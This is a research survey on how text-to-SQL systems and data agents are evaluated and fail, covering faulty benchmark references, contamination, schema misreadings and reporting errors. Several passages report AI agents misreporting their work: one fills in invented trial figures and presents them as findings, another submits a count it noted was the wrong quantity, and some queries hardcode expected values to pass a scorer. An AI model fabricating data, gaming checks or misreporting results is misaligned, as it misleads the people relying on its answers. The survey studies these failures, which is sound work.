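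These lower scores can understate the systems' accuracy, because SpotIt compares each query with a reference that may itself be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the CSC-32B queries that SpotIt had shown to differ from the reference. The generated query was at fault in 26% of the cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference was wrong. If the same proportions hold for all 207 of CSC-32B's affected queries, about 54 were real errors that had earned a point by coincidence. They account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points by which its score dropped.

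One faulty reference query is meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal results as "-" or "+-". The annotator wrote a condition meaning "not '-', or '+-'", but the database treats the second half as false, so the query still accepts patients with "+-". It happened to return the right date of birth on BIRD's data, and all ten systems wrote queries that differed from it.

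Agreement among systems was a useful sign of a faulty reference query. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test, but SpotIt found that none of their queries was equivalent to the reference. The researchers checked these and found that the reference was faulty in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed BIRD's test on another 294 questions. If the references are at fault there too, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on the uncorrected development set.

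SpotIt is harder to apply to more complex queries. On the 135 SQLite questions in Spider 2.0, it lowered GPT-5's score from 42.2% to 36.3%, but it could translate only about half of the query pairs.

Coincidental matches also matter in training. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, developers often reward a query whose result matches the reference. Zhu and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 32.8% for this reward, so training can reinforce wrong queries.

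### Different rules for comparing results

A score also depends on how strictly testers compare a query's result with the reference result, as the question about Mercer University showed. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that testing programs differ in how they treat row order, empty results and extra columns.

BIRD's rule, for example, compares sets of rows, so it ignores duplicates. Suppose the shop asks for the order number of every shipped order. A query that joins orders to shipments returns 101 twice, once for each parcel. Under BIRD's rule, it still matches a reference query that returns 101 once, but it would fail under a rule that counts duplicates.

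The toolkit, Text2SQL-Eval, calculates more than a dozen measures for the same set of queries. Four of them compare results: an exact match, a match that counts only if the results aren't empty, a looser match that allows extra or missing columns, and BIRD's rule. A question can have several reference queries, and the system's highest score against any of them counts. Where these measures are inconclusive, a language model acts as a judge, gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains its verdict. Users can quickly find correct answers that the usual score misses by searching for those that the judge accepted and the exact match rejected.

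### Reference answers that go out of date

Some of the databases in Spider 2.0-Snow are live, so their contents change, but the reference answers come from an earlier state of the data. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 answers that did not match the reference answers. The company attributes 20 of the mismatches to changed data, five to differences between database systems, three to databases that their owners had withdrawn, and only four to errors in the queries.

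Some of the changes are small, such as a count of users in an online shop that went from 465 to 467 and a home price index that went from 6.55 to 6.8. Others are large, such as a revenue difference that went from 4,659.15 to 32,785.17. One reference query calculated people's ages from the current date, so its answer changed every year.

The differences between systems arose because many of the benchmark's queries had been adapted from BigQuery to Snowflake. Snowflake lacks BigQuery's function for calculating the statistical significance of a correlation, for example. In another case, a tiny difference in how the systems handle decimal numbers changed a count of overtakes in motor racing from 28 to 20.

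Emergence AI's *Spider2-E* is a corrected version of the benchmark. The company removed the 20 tasks with changed data and the three with missing databases, leaving 524 of the original 547. For the five tasks affected by differences between systems, it also accepted Snowflake's result. The company found these cases in its own tests, and it had an interest in blaming the benchmark for its system's failures. But it published the cause it assigned to each of the 32 cases, so others can check them.

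Emergence AI also changed the scoring program to catch answers written directly into a query. The original program checks mainly the output, so a query can pass by listing the expected values without looking them up. The company found one such query among the 32. The new program rejects queries that read from no table, as well as queries with a built-in lookup list in which at least two entries return ready-made text of 20 characters or more.

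### Public answers and training data

A system can also score well because its developers have seen the test or its model was trained on it. In December 2024, Lei and colleagues released Spider 2.0's questions and reference answers so that teams could test their own systems. They also released a small share of the reference queries to help teams write prompts, but advised against training models on them. In April 2025, they published the list of tables that each question needs. Teams that use this list must declare it, and their scores do not count in the ranking.

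It is harder to know what a model saw in training. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had memorized benchmark questions by rewording them. A model that has memorized a question should do worse as the wording moves away from the original, while rewording should have little effect on a model that understands the question.

The researchers had GPT-5 write ten new versions of each question and ranked them by how far their grammatical structure was from the original. They then tested six models on four benchmarks. On Spider 1.0 (2018), every model's accuracy fell by more than 10 to 15 points on the most distant versions. On SParC and CoSQL (both 2019), accuracy held steady for the closer versions and then fell. On BIRD (2023), it hardly changed.

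The same pattern appears in Kendall's τ, which is −1 if accuracy falls at every step away from the original wording and 0 if there is no trend. On the three older benchmarks, τ was mostly between −0.6 and −0.95. On BIRD it was between −0.46 and −0.11, and for most models the uncertainty range included zero.

The result suggests that models have memorized the older benchmarks, but does not prove it. GPT-5 may have changed the meaning of some questions when rewording them. When people checked a sample from Spider, they judged over 85% of the new versions equivalent to the originals, and the share did not depend on the distance. Other differences between the benchmarks could also have contributed, since only one of the four is recent. The test also detects only memory of the wording, and a model that has learned a benchmark's databases could answer a reworded question just as easily.

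BIRD scores provide a second check on contamination. The BIRD team tested 16 models on the revised development set, which is public, and on the hidden test set. Models that had memorized the public questions should have done better on those, but 13 of the 16 did slightly better on the hidden set. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 68.97% on the public set and 70.43% on the hidden one. Although the team had rewritten some of the public questions, which would weaken the effect of memorization, the two checks together suggest that contamination did not greatly inflate BIRD scores for models of that period. Neither check covers the newest models.

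### How can a system score 90% against faulty references?

Native mini reached the top of Spider 2.0-Snow with a score of 90.31%, which means 53 of its 547 answers were marked wrong. Jin and colleagues could check 121 of the benchmark's examples, less than a quarter of the total, and found 76 of them faulty. A system that always gave the correct answer should have been marked wrong on many of those 76.

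Timing is part of the explanation. Jin and colleagues audited the version of 20 August 2025, and they note that the Spider team updated its reference queries on 29 October. On the same day, Lei and colleagues announced that they had fixed a problem in the scoring program and updated the affected leaderboard entries, without mentioning the audit. The 62.8% rate therefore applies to an older version of the benchmark than the one recent systems faced. Some problems remained after the revision, since Emergence AI still found them in its April 2026 tests.

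Another part is that, according to Emergence AI, the scoring program compares each result with stored answers instead of using the reference queries, and any match counts. The benchmark has 1,544 stored answers for its 547 tasks, or nearly three per task. A correct answer can therefore earn the point even if the published query is wrong. Some faults in the queries may also not affect the result. For example, several reference queries leave out anything that happened after midnight on the last day of a period, which matters only if the database has records for that day.

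Both explanations are compatible with an honest and accurate system, but they do not cover everything. In seven of the audited examples, a system had to remove quotation marks from the output to earn the point, though the question did not say so. A developer could learn this from the published queries, which the Spider team's rules allow teams to use in designing prompts. A system built this way would reproduce the benchmark's conventions, including some of its mistakes.

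In the May 2026 scores, Genloop Sentinel v2 Pro had 96.70%, so it failed only 18 tasks. Emergence AI had counted 28 tasks on which changed data, missing databases or differences between systems stopped a sound query from matching the stored answer, so Genloop's system must have passed at least ten of them. Genloop may have run its queries before the data changed, Emergence AI may have misjudged some of the causes, or the system may have been tuned to the stored answers. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

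The scores above 90% most likely reflect a combination of better systems, corrected references, several accepted answers per task and long tuning against a public test. They are therefore good evidence that a system can match the expected answers on databases its developers have studied, but much weaker evidence about a new database, where other systems have scored far lower than on Spider 2.0-Snow.

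## Does the query carry out the plan the agent stated?

A benchmark score shows how often answers are wrong, but not which step produced the error. An agent turns a question into a plan, the plan into a query, and the query's result into a reported answer. The meaning can change at each of these points, as the shop's question about revenue from shipped orders shows:

| Where the meaning changes | What the agent does | What it reports |
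|---|---|---|
| From question to plan | It plans to add up all orders, without checking whether they have shipped. | 230, which becomes wrong as soon as one order is waiting to ship |
| From plan to query | It plans to count each order once, but its query joins orders to shipments and counts order 101 twice. | 330 |
| From result to reported answer | Its query correctly returns 230, the total for all time. | "Revenue this month was 230." |

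People who cannot read SQL can check only the plan and the reported answer, so they rely on the query doing what the plan says. On simple questions, the tables and columns in the query nearly always match those in the stated steps. On harder questions, the code often fails to carry out a sound plan, sometimes because of a detail that no plan would mention.

### The Data Agent Benchmark

The most detailed evidence on harder questions comes from the Data Agent Benchmark, which Ma and colleagues built after interviewing six companies developing data agents. Its 104 questions cover 17 datasets in four database systems (PostgreSQL, MongoDB, SQLite and DuckDB), and each question needs data from at least two databases. The agent has to match identifiers with different formats in 73% of the questions and extract values from free text in 84%. In 62%, it needs knowledge that the data does not contain,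 such as the rule that stock volatility calculations should use prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

The researchers made public data, which tends to be clean, messier. In a dataset of government contracts, they rewrote the amounts as text in many styles, such as "1.5M" and "one million five hundred thousand dollars". They also swapped similar characters in the identifiers, such as the digit 0 and the letter O, to imitate scanning errors.

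Three agents each made five attempts at every question. In the main test, they had a description of each database and a file of hints about quirks in the data. They then worked without the hints, and finally without the descriptions as well. The table shows pass@1, averaged so that every dataset counts equally.

| Agent | With descriptions and hints | Without hints | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
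| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple four-tool harness | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 48% | 50% | 43% |

The best agent's pass@5 was 70%, so on about 30% of the questions, a user who asked five times would not have received a correct answer.

Removing the descriptions and hints changed accuracy by at most five points, which suggests that missing documentation was not the main obstacle for these agents. Changes on individual datasets were larger. Without hints, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 67% to 27% on a dataset of music sales and rose from 66% to 91% on one of business reviews. These datasets have only three and seven questions, so chance may explain part of the change. Hints can also mislead agents. When asked which salesperson closed deals fastest, one agent found the right answer but replaced it with a wrong one because of a hint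 about corrupted identifiers that applied only to other questions.

Newer systems score much higher. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 94.67%, which ranked first among 40 leaderboard entries at submission. That score is from an earlier, easier version of the benchmark, with 54 questions over 12 datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 60% on those 12 datasets and about 30% on the five found only in the full version.

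The improvement is still large. None of the three agents in the main test solved any questions about patents. The new system must have solved some, because a system that failed all of them could score at most 91.7% on the smaller version. Much of the gain came from a newer model and a better harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.51% in the benchmark's standard harness, and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.13% in the developers' own. The last ten points came from a component that learns which columns play the same role in different databases, such as identifying a customer. The developers have not released their code.

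### Why the wrong answers were wrong

To find out why runs failed, two of the benchmark's creators read 30 failed runs on a dataset of book reviews and defined several kinds of failure. They then had GPT-5 label one failed run for each pair of question and agent, 196 in all, and later repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5's labels | GPT-5.4's labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
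| Incorrect implementation | 57% | 44% | A search for the year of publication picks up part of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book. |
| Incorrect plan | 31% | 42% | The agent averages each book's average rating instead of averaging all the ratings. |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% | The agent looks for a book's language in the wrong text column. |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% | The agent refuses to answer. |

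In the example of an incorrect plan, the agent was asked which decade of publication has the highest average rating. It averaged the ratings of each book, then averaged those figures for each decade, which gives a book with one rating as much weight as a book with a thousand. The shop's orders show the same effect. Ana's two orders average 75 and Ben's single order is 80, so the average of the two customers' averages is 77.5, while the average of the three orders is 76.67. The question about decades doesn't specify which calculation to use, but the intended one is the average of all ratings.

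Other plans left out a condition or added one. One agent was asked for books with a perfect average rating of 5.0 but never applied that requirement. Another read only 200 reviews and 500 books, though the question included no such limit.

In the example of wrong data, the agent's final script never searched the details column, which holds the language. The script included details among the columns to search for the word "English", but the agent's earlier query had not fetched it, so the script searched only the others. Someone who read only the script could easily have missed this.

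The ISBN error is even harder to detect from a plan. To find the year of publication, the agent's script collected every four-digit run starting with 19 or 20 and kept the smallest. For a book published in 2004, this produced 1932, which came from the ISBN. A plan to "extract the year of publication, group the books by decade and average the ratings" would have been correct but would not have revealed the error. Similar mistakes occurred in a dataset of cancer patients, where a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE".

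### How reliable are the labels?

One of the researchers labelled 30 runs by hand to check GPT-5's labels. The two sets matched exactly in 20 cases (67%), matched partly in three and disagreed in seven. GPT-5.4 ranked the kinds of failure in the same order as GPT-5, but the gap between implementation errors and plan errors was only two points instead of 26. The two models' agreement on the three main kinds, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.42 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The labels are good evidence that most failures came from planning or implementation rather than from choosing the wrong data, but they do not establish whether plan errors or implementation errors are more common.

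The boundary between a plan and its implementation is also unclear. The instructions to the judging model give this example of an implementation error: an agent computes an overall average by dividing by the number of unique entities instead of the number of records. That is very close to the average of averages, which the researchers treat as a plan error. The right label depends on whether the agent meant to weight every book equally, and the log of its actions may not show that.

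The labels also don't measure whether the query matches anything the agent said. "Plan" here means the logic of the solution, which the judging model has to infer from the log. Gemini's instructions told it not to output explanations or reasoning. The 57% is therefore not the share of failures in which a query departed from a stated plan.

Some agents wrote a plan first. Husain (2026), summarizing a talk by benchmark co-author Shreya Shankar in *Evals for Data Agents*, reports that agents often kept to their first plan even after the data contradicted it. In such cases the query matches the plan, but both are wrong.

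A plan can also be incomplete from the start, and checking the queries against it won't reveal what is missing. *DAComp* (2025), a paper on another benchmark for data agents, describes an agent whose plan left out two data sources that the task needed. The agent analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and the missing records biased all its later calculations.

### The weakest stage changes with the model

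*ProSPy* gives a different view of where errors arise, because its system divides the work between SQL and Python. The model first selects the relevant tables and columns, then uses SQL to build intermediate tables, and finally analyses those tables in Python.

The open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 failed most often when building the intermediate tables. These errors caused failures on 27.6% of all questions, slightly under half of its total failures. Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer of these errors and failed most often in the Python analysis, on 21.4% of all questions, slightly over half of its total failures. Choosing the wrong tables or columns caused fewer failures for both models, as in the Data Agent Benchmark.

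A stronger model can thus remove one bottleneck and leave another, so after someone replaces the model in a data agent, the old checks may no longer cover the most common errors. A mistake in one stage can also cause a failure in another, as when a faulty intermediate table makes a sound Python script return a wrong result. The shares count each failure under the stage the researchers assigned it to, though other stages may also contain mistakes.

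### Measuring whether the steps match the query

To compare an agent's stated steps with its query, researchers need steps that a program can read. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, trained two small models to produce such steps. Their system, VGSG-CoT, is for clinicians who want to query hospital records without knowing SQL. Before the final query, the model writes a series of steps, each with an English sentence and a fragment of SQL. A step may choose a table, a column or a stored value, join two tables, or set the final calculation.

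The researchers then check the match in both directions. Coverage is the share of the elements in the steps that also appear in the final query. Traceability is the share of the elements in the final query that also appear in the steps. For each type of element e, such as tables or columns,

$$\text{Cov}_e = \frac{|S_e \cap F_e|}{|S_e|}, \qquad \text{Trc}_e = \frac{|S_e \cap F_e|}{|F_e|}$$

where S is the set of elements in the steps, F is the set in the final query, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. Suppose the steps for the shop question name the orders, shipments and customers tables, but the final query uses only orders and shipments. For tables, coverage is 2/3, because the query dropped one table that the steps had promised. Traceability is 2/2, because the steps had mentioned everything in the query. If the steps named only orders and the query used orders and shipments,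 coverage would be 1/1 and traceability 1/2. Low traceability is the more worrying result for a reader of the steps, since the query then does something that the steps don't mention.

Qiu and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions from MIMICSQL, a benchmark built on a hospital's critical-care records. The queries matched the stated plans almost perfectly, with traceability of 100% for every type of element and coverage of at least 99.95%. On Spider 1.0, which has more varied databases, traceability was again 100% and coverage was at least 99.59%.

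These scores compare the query only with the SQL fragments in the steps, not with the English sentences that a clinician would read. If a sentence mentioned procedures while its fragment searched the diagnoses table, neither score would fall. The measures also compare only lists of elements, so if the steps declared the same faulty join as the query, the shop's wrong total of 330 would still come with perfect coverage and traceability. The questions are structurally simple too, since no MIMICSQL query contains another query inside it.

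### Consistent steps and wrong answers

The same study shows how little this match reveals about accuracy. Qiu and colleagues trained the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways:

| What the model learned to write | Execution accuracy | Traceability | Value conditions in the steps that name a stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query only | 0.907 | not applicable | not applicable |
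| Steps, then the query | 0.870 | 100% | 88.86% |
| Steps, then the query, with evidence from the database | 0.943 | 100% | 97.17% |

Adding the steps lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The model that wrote steps correctly answered 22 questions that the query-only model missed, but it failed on 59 that the query-only model got right. The study used small models. According to the study, written reasoning tends to help larger models more, so the loss may not occur with the models that companies now use.

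Accuracy recovered when the researchers added evidence from the database. Their program searches the stored values for words in the question and adds the matches to the model's prompt, with the table and column of each one. After the model writes its query, the program replaces misspelled values with the closest stored ones. This raised accuracy by 7.3 points, but traceability, the score for consistency, stayed at 100% and so did not reflect the improvement.

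Without the evidence, 122 of the 130 wrong queries used the wrong table, column or value. For a question about patients who underwent drug detoxification, the model searched the prescriptions table instead of the procedures table. The steps contained the same mistake, which has some value because a clinician who reads "join the prescriptions table" may notice that detoxification is a procedure.

Another question shows how a consistent explanation can accompany a wrong query even with the evidence. Someone asks for the number of patients with the ICD-9 code 5771. ICD-9 is a system of numerical codes for medical conditions and treatments, and the database contains this code in two tables. As a diagnosis, 5771 means chronic pancreatitis. As a procedure, it means radical cystectomy, the surgical removal of the bladder. The model's steps say that it will join the patient table to the diagnoses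 table and look for 5771 there. Its query does so, in outline:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT demographic.subject_id)
FROM demographic
INNER JOIN diagnoses
    ON demographic.hadm_id = diagnoses.hadm_id
WHERE diagnoses.icd9_code = '5771';
```

The first line counts each patient once. The join links patients to their diagnoses by hospital admission number, and the last line keeps only patients with the code. The reference query is the same except that it uses the procedures table, so it counts patients who had the operation.

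The query carries out the stated steps exactly, but the benchmark marks the answer wrong. The error arose in turning the question into a plan, partly because the question doesn't say which kind of code it means. Someone interested in bladder surgery could see from the word "diagnoses" in the steps that the model had counted something else, which the number alone wouldn't show. But they would have to know what the answer should cover and take the time to check.

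### Do agents do what they say?

Outside data work, some measurements have suggested that agents often say one thing and do another. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that most of this apparent mismatch came from how it was measured. The study used Texas Hold'em poker, where an agent can fold, check, call or raise, and a program can calculate a reasonable action to compare with the agent's choice.

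Wang first used a common method, in which a program searches the agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treats the last one as its conclusion. By this measure, the conclusion contradicted the action in 26.4% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But agents often mention several options before they choose, so the program can easily pick the wrong one in a sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger". When Wang told the agents to state their decision on a separate, labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a rate of 1.4%.

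The link between the reasoning and the conclusion was weaker. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to justify a call. It correctly restated the rule it had received, to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but then called because the hand seemed marginal. Misapplied rules of this kind made up 33.4% of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, but only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

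Poker is a much simpler test than data analysis because an action is one of four words, while a query can depart from a plan in its tables, filters, joins or arithmetic. The rates of 0.7% to 1.8% should therefore not be read as estimates for SQL. As in poker, a study that infers a data agent's plan from loose prose may find mismatches that do not exist. A labelled decision or an SQL fragment beside each step avoids this problem.

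### From the result to the reported answer

Researchers have studied the last step, from the query's result to the reply, less than the others. Most text-to-SQL scores don't cover the reply. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy of up to 92.2% on questions about crime in Chicago, but notes that this figure doesn't measure whether the final worded answers are correct. The Data Agent Benchmark does check the final reply, but its scripts look only for the correct answer, so a reply that also contains a false statement can pass.

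In the most serious kind of error, an agent reports data that it never obtained. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, describes a case in which an agent using the model MiniMax M3 was combining the results of several animal-feeding trials. The figures from one trial were in image tables that the agent's tool could not read, so its code filled in numbers based on fragments of text and an assumed weight gain for the control group. The agent then reported effect sizes and confidence intervals as findings, with more precision than the invented numbers could support. It did label the step a "reconstruction", and some of its other data was genuine. The paper describes this kind of failure as rare.

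Agents more often copy a real number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 540 questions about documents US companies file with the financial regulator. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

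The researchers check separately whether each reported number matches its source and whether it describes what the agent says it describes. Their measure of "right number, wrong account" errors is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,(1 - B_i)$$

where N is the number of figures they could check, V is 1 if figure i matches its source, and B is 1 if the agent attaches it to the right organization, item, period, unit and scope. If an agent reports ten figures, copies nine correctly and mislabels three of those nine, the rate is 3/10.

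Across Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, such errors made up 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed at least one check. On questions about groups of investment firms, about 91% of the figures matched their source, but fewer than half also described the right thing. Claude also reported $542 as "$0.54 million" because it read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars.

These agents searched documents and did not write SQL, so the rates may differ for databases. The "wrong account" category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which is closer to a planning error than a reporting error. Some errors arose because the search had not found the right passage. In a separate test, the search retrieved everything the agent needed for only 57% of the questions.

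The same confusion occurs when agents do query a database. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of company data tasks, includes a question about how many location reports a courier app sent in January. The app sends a report at every event in a job, and every half hour while a courier is waiting for work. For waiting periods, the data warehouse keeps only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed runs, 29 returned 13,575,751, the number of reports the warehouse had kept. The correct figure was 14,541,453, about 7% more.

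In one of these runs, GPT-6 Astra examined the times of the stored reports and wrote that its count did not establish how many the app had sent. It submitted the count anyway, presenting a correct count of stored reports as the number sent. Only one run passed, by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a high reasoning setting. It estimated the missing half-hourly reports from gaps in the report numbers, added them, and checked the total in a second way.

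Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can learn from a coding agent's final report and from the full record of its work. For the three agents in one comparison, accuracy on questions about the state of the task was 39 to 49 points lower with the report alone. Omission was the largest cause of the gap for every agent. The study covers programming rather than data questions, but a data agent's short reply has the same weakness. If the reply in the courier example had given only the total, the person who asked would have had no reason to suspect that the warehouse had discarded some of the reports.

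## How do models misread a database?

An agent misreads a database when it connects the words of a question to the wrong table, column or value. In the Data Agent Benchmark, choosing the wrong data caused only 11% to 13% of failures. On databases with cryptic names, misreading can be the main cause. The shop database shows four common kinds, if the shop also keeps a table of price quotes:

| Misreading | What the agent does | What comes back |
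|---|---|---|
| An invented column | To find revenue, it adds up a column called revenue, which does not exist. | An error message |
| A real column with the wrong meaning | To count the orders above 75, it counts those with an order_id above 75. | 3 instead of 2 |
| The wrong one of several similar tables | To find revenue, it adds up the price quotes. | A total that includes quotes no customer accepted |
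| A value spelled differently | To count Ana's orders, it searches for "ana", but the table has "Ana". | 0 instead of 2 |

### Guessing names or looking them up

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 logs of agents working on simulated office tasks. In the database tasks, the agent received a question about a company's orders but no description of the database tables. It could list the tables, read the schema and run queries, in up to 20 steps. The three models were open-weight models from 2025. The results table shows how many of 30 runs each model got right.

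| Model | One question, joining two tables | Six questions on the same tables |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 13 |
| Granite 4 Small | 13 | 5 |

On the single question, DeepSeek read the schema before it wrote a query. In 27 of its 30 runs, it also listed the region codes in the database before filtering on one.

Granite first guessed that the table was called orders and got an error, because the real name was enterprise_orders. It then listed the tables, guessed a column name, got another error and finally read the schema. This worked in 13 runs. In the others, it kept guessing column names or left the region out of the query and counted orders from all regions. Llama also guessed names in some runs, but it nearly always recovered. When the task included an instruction to read the schema first, Granite got all 30 runs right.

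Reading the schema did not prevent the other misreadings. One question asked how many orders were above a given amount, such as 24734. In both of its failed runs on the single-question task, Llama compared the amount with ORD_ID, the order number, instead of ORD_AMT, the order amount. Granite did the same in some runs after seeing the schema. Roig suggests that models rarely see such non-round amounts in their SQL training examples.

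A third task had six tables but needed only three. One of the unneeded tables listed products with a base price. DeepSeek failed 10 of its 30 runs, each time because it multiplied this price by the order amount, which was already the revenue. Granite sometimes made the same mistake. In four runs, Granite read the schema, decided that a necessary table was missing and gave up.

Guessed values caused wrong answers too. Granite filtered on "SW" as a region code without checking which codes existed, got 0 and reported it. When a question named a company that was not in the database, DeepSeek searched for it, found that it was missing, and then used the figures of a company with a similar name instead of giving the correct answer, 0. DeepSeek's success rate on the six questions rose from 53% to 88% when the task included instructions to read the schema first and to answer 0 for missing companies.

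These models are more than a year old and ran without extended reasoning, so the failure rates probably overstate how often current models make such mistakes.

### Cryptic names

Company databases often contain names that a newcomer cannot understand. In SAP's S/4HANA business software, for example, a delivery date appears as BSTLDAT. *DoubleAgent* (Elkholy, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at TU Darmstadt and SAP, measured how much such names matter.

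One study took 50 databases from Spider 2.0-Snow, with 2,951 tables, 259,482 columns and 276 questions. It split every table and column name into words and used GPT-5-Mini to turn each word into a German abbreviation, because SAP's names also come from German. TOTAL_AMOUNT, for example, became GSM_BTG, from "Gesamt" and "Betrag". The questions and data stayed the same, so any drop in accuracy had to come from the names.

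All the agents used GPT-5-Mini. Some runs also included the benchmark's documents, which explain specialist terms and columns for 56 of the questions.

| Agent | Documents | Original names | Cryptic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Agent | no | 41.6% | 10.9% |
| Spider-Agent | yes | 53.6% | 29.3% |
| DoubleAgent without its knowledge graph | yes | 54.4% | 40.9% |
| DoubleAgent | no | 51.5% | 43.6% |
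| DoubleAgent | yes | 60.4% | 55.1% |

Spider-Agent lost 24 to 31 points. The 10.9% figure deserves some caution because Spider-Agent solved about 51 more of the questions with cryptic names when it had documents, yet only 56 questions have documents. Either the documents turned nearly all of those 56 questions from failures into successes, or something else differed between the runs. The loss was large in both cases.

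DoubleAgent, the researchers' own system, can also search a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that here explains what each cryptic name means. Even without the graph, it handled the cryptic names much better than Spider-Agent. It ran an average of 10.6 SQL queries per question, compared with Spider-Agent's 4.2, and worked out some names by trial and error. With the graph, errors in finding the right tables and columns fell from 83 to 44, and mistakes in writing the SQL became the most common problem.

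The researchers built the graph from the original, readable names, so it worked as a nearly complete dictionary, which a company's documentation would not. They also tested the approach on 516 questions about a real SAP system, where the agent had to write requests to a web interface. A knowledge graph raised the share of correct requests from 31.8% to 46.9%. The most common error was choosing the wrong service out of thousands.

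GPT-5-Mini is a small model, and stronger ones may do better. But Khoeurn and colleagues replaced real names with codes and found that even a strong model can fail on cryptic names if it cannot look anything up.

### The same data in ten designs

A database's structure can also mislead a model, even when the names are clear. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same data about an invented social media platform in ten databases with different structures.

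The designs differ mainly in how they store subtypes. On this platform, for example, a live stream is one kind of live content. One design stores all live content in a single table with a type column, while another gives live streams their own table. The designs also differ in how they store lists and links between tables.

Four models received each schema and 15 questions, and wrote one query per question without seeing any data. Each question had the same correct answer in all ten schemas, so the researchers measured how often a model's queries for two schemas returned the same result. They repeated the test on a retailer's database, with clearer questions and some newer models.

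| Model family | Agreement, social media | Agreement, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that made the same mistake in every design would score 100%.

On the social media data, no design suited every model:

- Gemini was least consistent on a design that merged special kinds of content into broader tables, and on one that mixed several approaches.
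- GPT did comparatively well on the merged designs. It did worst on two opposite designs, one with a single table for all accounts and another for all content, and one with a complete table for each kind.
- Claude was consistent on designs with a separate table for each level of the hierarchy, such as accounts, creators and streamers. It agreed least between designs at opposite extremes.
- DeepSeek was inconsistent on most of them.

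With only 15 questions, small differences between designs mean little.

Merged tables caused some of the clearest errors. One question asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams. In a merged design, the table also held live content that isn't a stream and has no host. Gemini counted all the rows without filtering by type, so its top result was an empty value with 2,000 streams. Claude left out the same filter when counting the clips made from each live stream and returned about 2,000 extra rows. In another design, a query about creators used the table of streamers, who are only some of the creators, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

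Separate tables could also mislead a model. One design recorded the links between clips and streams in a table of their own, which had no rows for streams without clips. Claude counted from that table, so its answer left out those streams instead of listing them with a count of zero.

Some errors were unrelated to the design. Queries searched for "clip" when the stored value was "Clip", and the database rejected one query because its counting function didn't specify what to count.

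DeepSeek also wrote two different queries for designs in which the relevant tables were identical, when asked which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel. One query was correct. The other added up the channels of all the creators a subscriber follows, so it wrongly included anyone who followed two creators with one channel each.

For the retail data, the researchers also gave the models a description of the entities, their relationships and the design choices. Agreement improved for every model, but about 10% of the results still differed.

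### Values that the question words differently

Models often have to find a database value that the user has worded differently. To test this, Koukouvinis, Katsogiannis-Meimarakis and Koutrika (2026), in *Comparison and Analysis of Value Linking in Text-to-SQL Systems*, built a set of 2,020 questions. They took BIRD and Spider questions that use a value exactly as the database stores it and changed the value's wording in one of 18 ways. The changes include typing errors, missing spaces, abbreviations ("Ad" for "Advertisement") and synonyms ("woman" for "female").

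The original benchmarks rarely test whether a model can find a stored value that the question words differently. About 87% of BIRD's development questions need a stored value, and 72% of those contain the exact value.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 received the question and the schema but could not look at the data. On the changed questions, their accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | BIRD questions with exact values | Questions with changed values |
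|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62% | 18% |

The share of their queries that used the correct stored value fell from 94% to 32%.

Systems that search the database for matching values did not all do better. Two that match mainly by spelling scored 25% and 13%, while OpenSearch-SQL, which matches by meaning, scored 57%, down from 74% on BIRD. When Koukouvinis and colleagues supplied the correct stored values, the text-to-SQL systems returned to roughly their original accuracy, so failing to find those values explains most of the loss.

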